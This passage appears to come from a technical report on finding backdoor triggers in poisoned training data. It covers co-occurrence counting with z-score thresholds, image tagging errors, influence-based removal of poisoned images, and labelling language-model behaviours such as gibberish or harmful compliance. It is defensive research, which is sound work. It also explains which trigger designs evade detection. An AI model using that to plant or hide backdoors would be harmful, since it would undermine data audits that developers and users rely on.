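| Features counted | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure |
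|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 9.4% | 3.0% | 37.3% |
| Pairs of neighbouring words | 100% | 3.5% | 94.8% |
| Grammatical patterns | 100% | 100% | 29.7% |

Counting pairs of words probably missed the rare-word attack because the researchers inserted the words at random positions. Each word's neighbours kept changing, so no single pair was common enough to stand out. However, the counted feature does not have to match the trigger exactly, since using counts of single words removed much of the effect of an attack whose trigger was sentence structure.

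For images, developers could use an object detector or a captioning model to tag each picture. The list of tags can be very long because the threshold rises slowly with the number of tests. With 10,000 tags and ten labels, there are 100,000 tests and the threshold is about 5.2. Testing all pairs of tags raises it to about 6.6.

Tagging errors are a bigger problem, and they are most likely for small, rare objects. Suppose a tagger finds 60% of the yellow stickers and also reports a sticker on 0.1% of the signs without one. It tags about 1,160 images, of which about 250 are labeled "speed limit", compared with 116 expected. The z-score falls from 46.5 to about 13, which is still high enough to keep the sticker on the list. If the tagger instead reports a sticker on 1% of clean signs, the z-score is about 4.5 and the count is only 1.1 times the expected one, so the sticker drops off the list.

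A tagger also reports only the features it has tags for. It might tag the cones in the lane-detection experiment but not their unusual arrangement, and it would have no tag for a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Wenger and colleagues published a tool that searches annotated image collections for objects that could serve as triggers. Developers could use its results to decide which tags to check most carefully, but it too can find only objects that somebody has annotated.

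Developers can do without a list by training models on the suspect data. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate how much each training image influences the model's answer for every other image. Poisoned images strengthen one another, so they search for a group with unusually strong mutual influence. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. Accuracy on images with the trigger was 11% to 76% without a defence, and 83% to 85% after they removed the suspicious images and retrained the model.

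The method required training 100,000 small networks for each setting and usually discarded a tenth of the dataset, which lowered clean accuracy by two or three percentage points. In the road-sign dataset, discarding a tenth would remove 100,000 images to get rid of 250. The method also failed at first in one setting with 5% poisoned images. Each network was trained on half of the data, which was enough to learn the trigger, so further poisoned images changed nothing and the trigger appeared weak. The method worked once each network was trained on 30% of the data instead.

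*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) also assumes that developers don't know the unwanted features beforehand. Its method alters an image until the classifier's output changes, then examines the alteration. If adding a sticker is enough to change the output from "stop" to "speed limit", the classifier is relying on the wrong feature. This method also requires a trained model, and someone or something has to judge whether the alteration was relevant.

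*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for correcting a model that relies on an unwanted feature. All but one require a record of whether the feature is present in each training image. Developers who discover the sticker by other means would still have to tag the images that contain it before using those methods.

### Outputs without labels

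Counting by label requires labels, and many systems produce other kinds of output. A lane detector outputs a position or a direction, which developers can divide into ranges and treat as labels. A backdoor that turns the direction by 20 degrees would then move images into a different range. Free text has no natural scale that developers could divide in the same way.

The theory of Wang, Kundu and colleagues also covers models that generate outputs, where an attack can again succeed if the triggered inputs are separate from the clean ones. To test this, they trained an image generator on handwritten digits and added an eleventh class whose target was a picture of a seven with a small square in the corner. They measured success by comparing the generated pictures with the target pictures, but someone checking the training data for an unknown backdoor has no target to compare with.

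Developers must therefore decide which behaviours to look for and turn each into a yes-or-no label, such as whether a response is gibberish, switches language, complies with a harmful request or runs a command. The counting then works as before. If one document in 1,000 is gibberish and a phrase occurs in 250 documents, the expected number of gibberish documents among them is 0.25. If all 250 are gibberish, chance cannot explain the difference. With 50 such behaviours and a vocabulary of 28,000 words, the threshold is about 5.7. Pretraining text also has no boundary between input and output, so developers would have to choose how much of the text after each phrase to examine.

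To avoid choosing behaviours, developers could treat each word in a response as a label and count how often it follows each word in a prompt. That makes 784 million pairs, and the threshold rises only to about 6.7. But ordinary language is full of words that go together. For example, questions that mention Paris get answers that mention France. A reviewer would have to find the planted link among a vast number of sensible ones.

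Some target behaviours would not favour particular words. An assistant can give slightly worse medical advice, or write code with a security flaw, in many different ways. Developers would need a person or another model to rate the responses, and would use the ratings as labels. Mistakes in the ratings would weaken the z-score just as a tagger's mistakes do.
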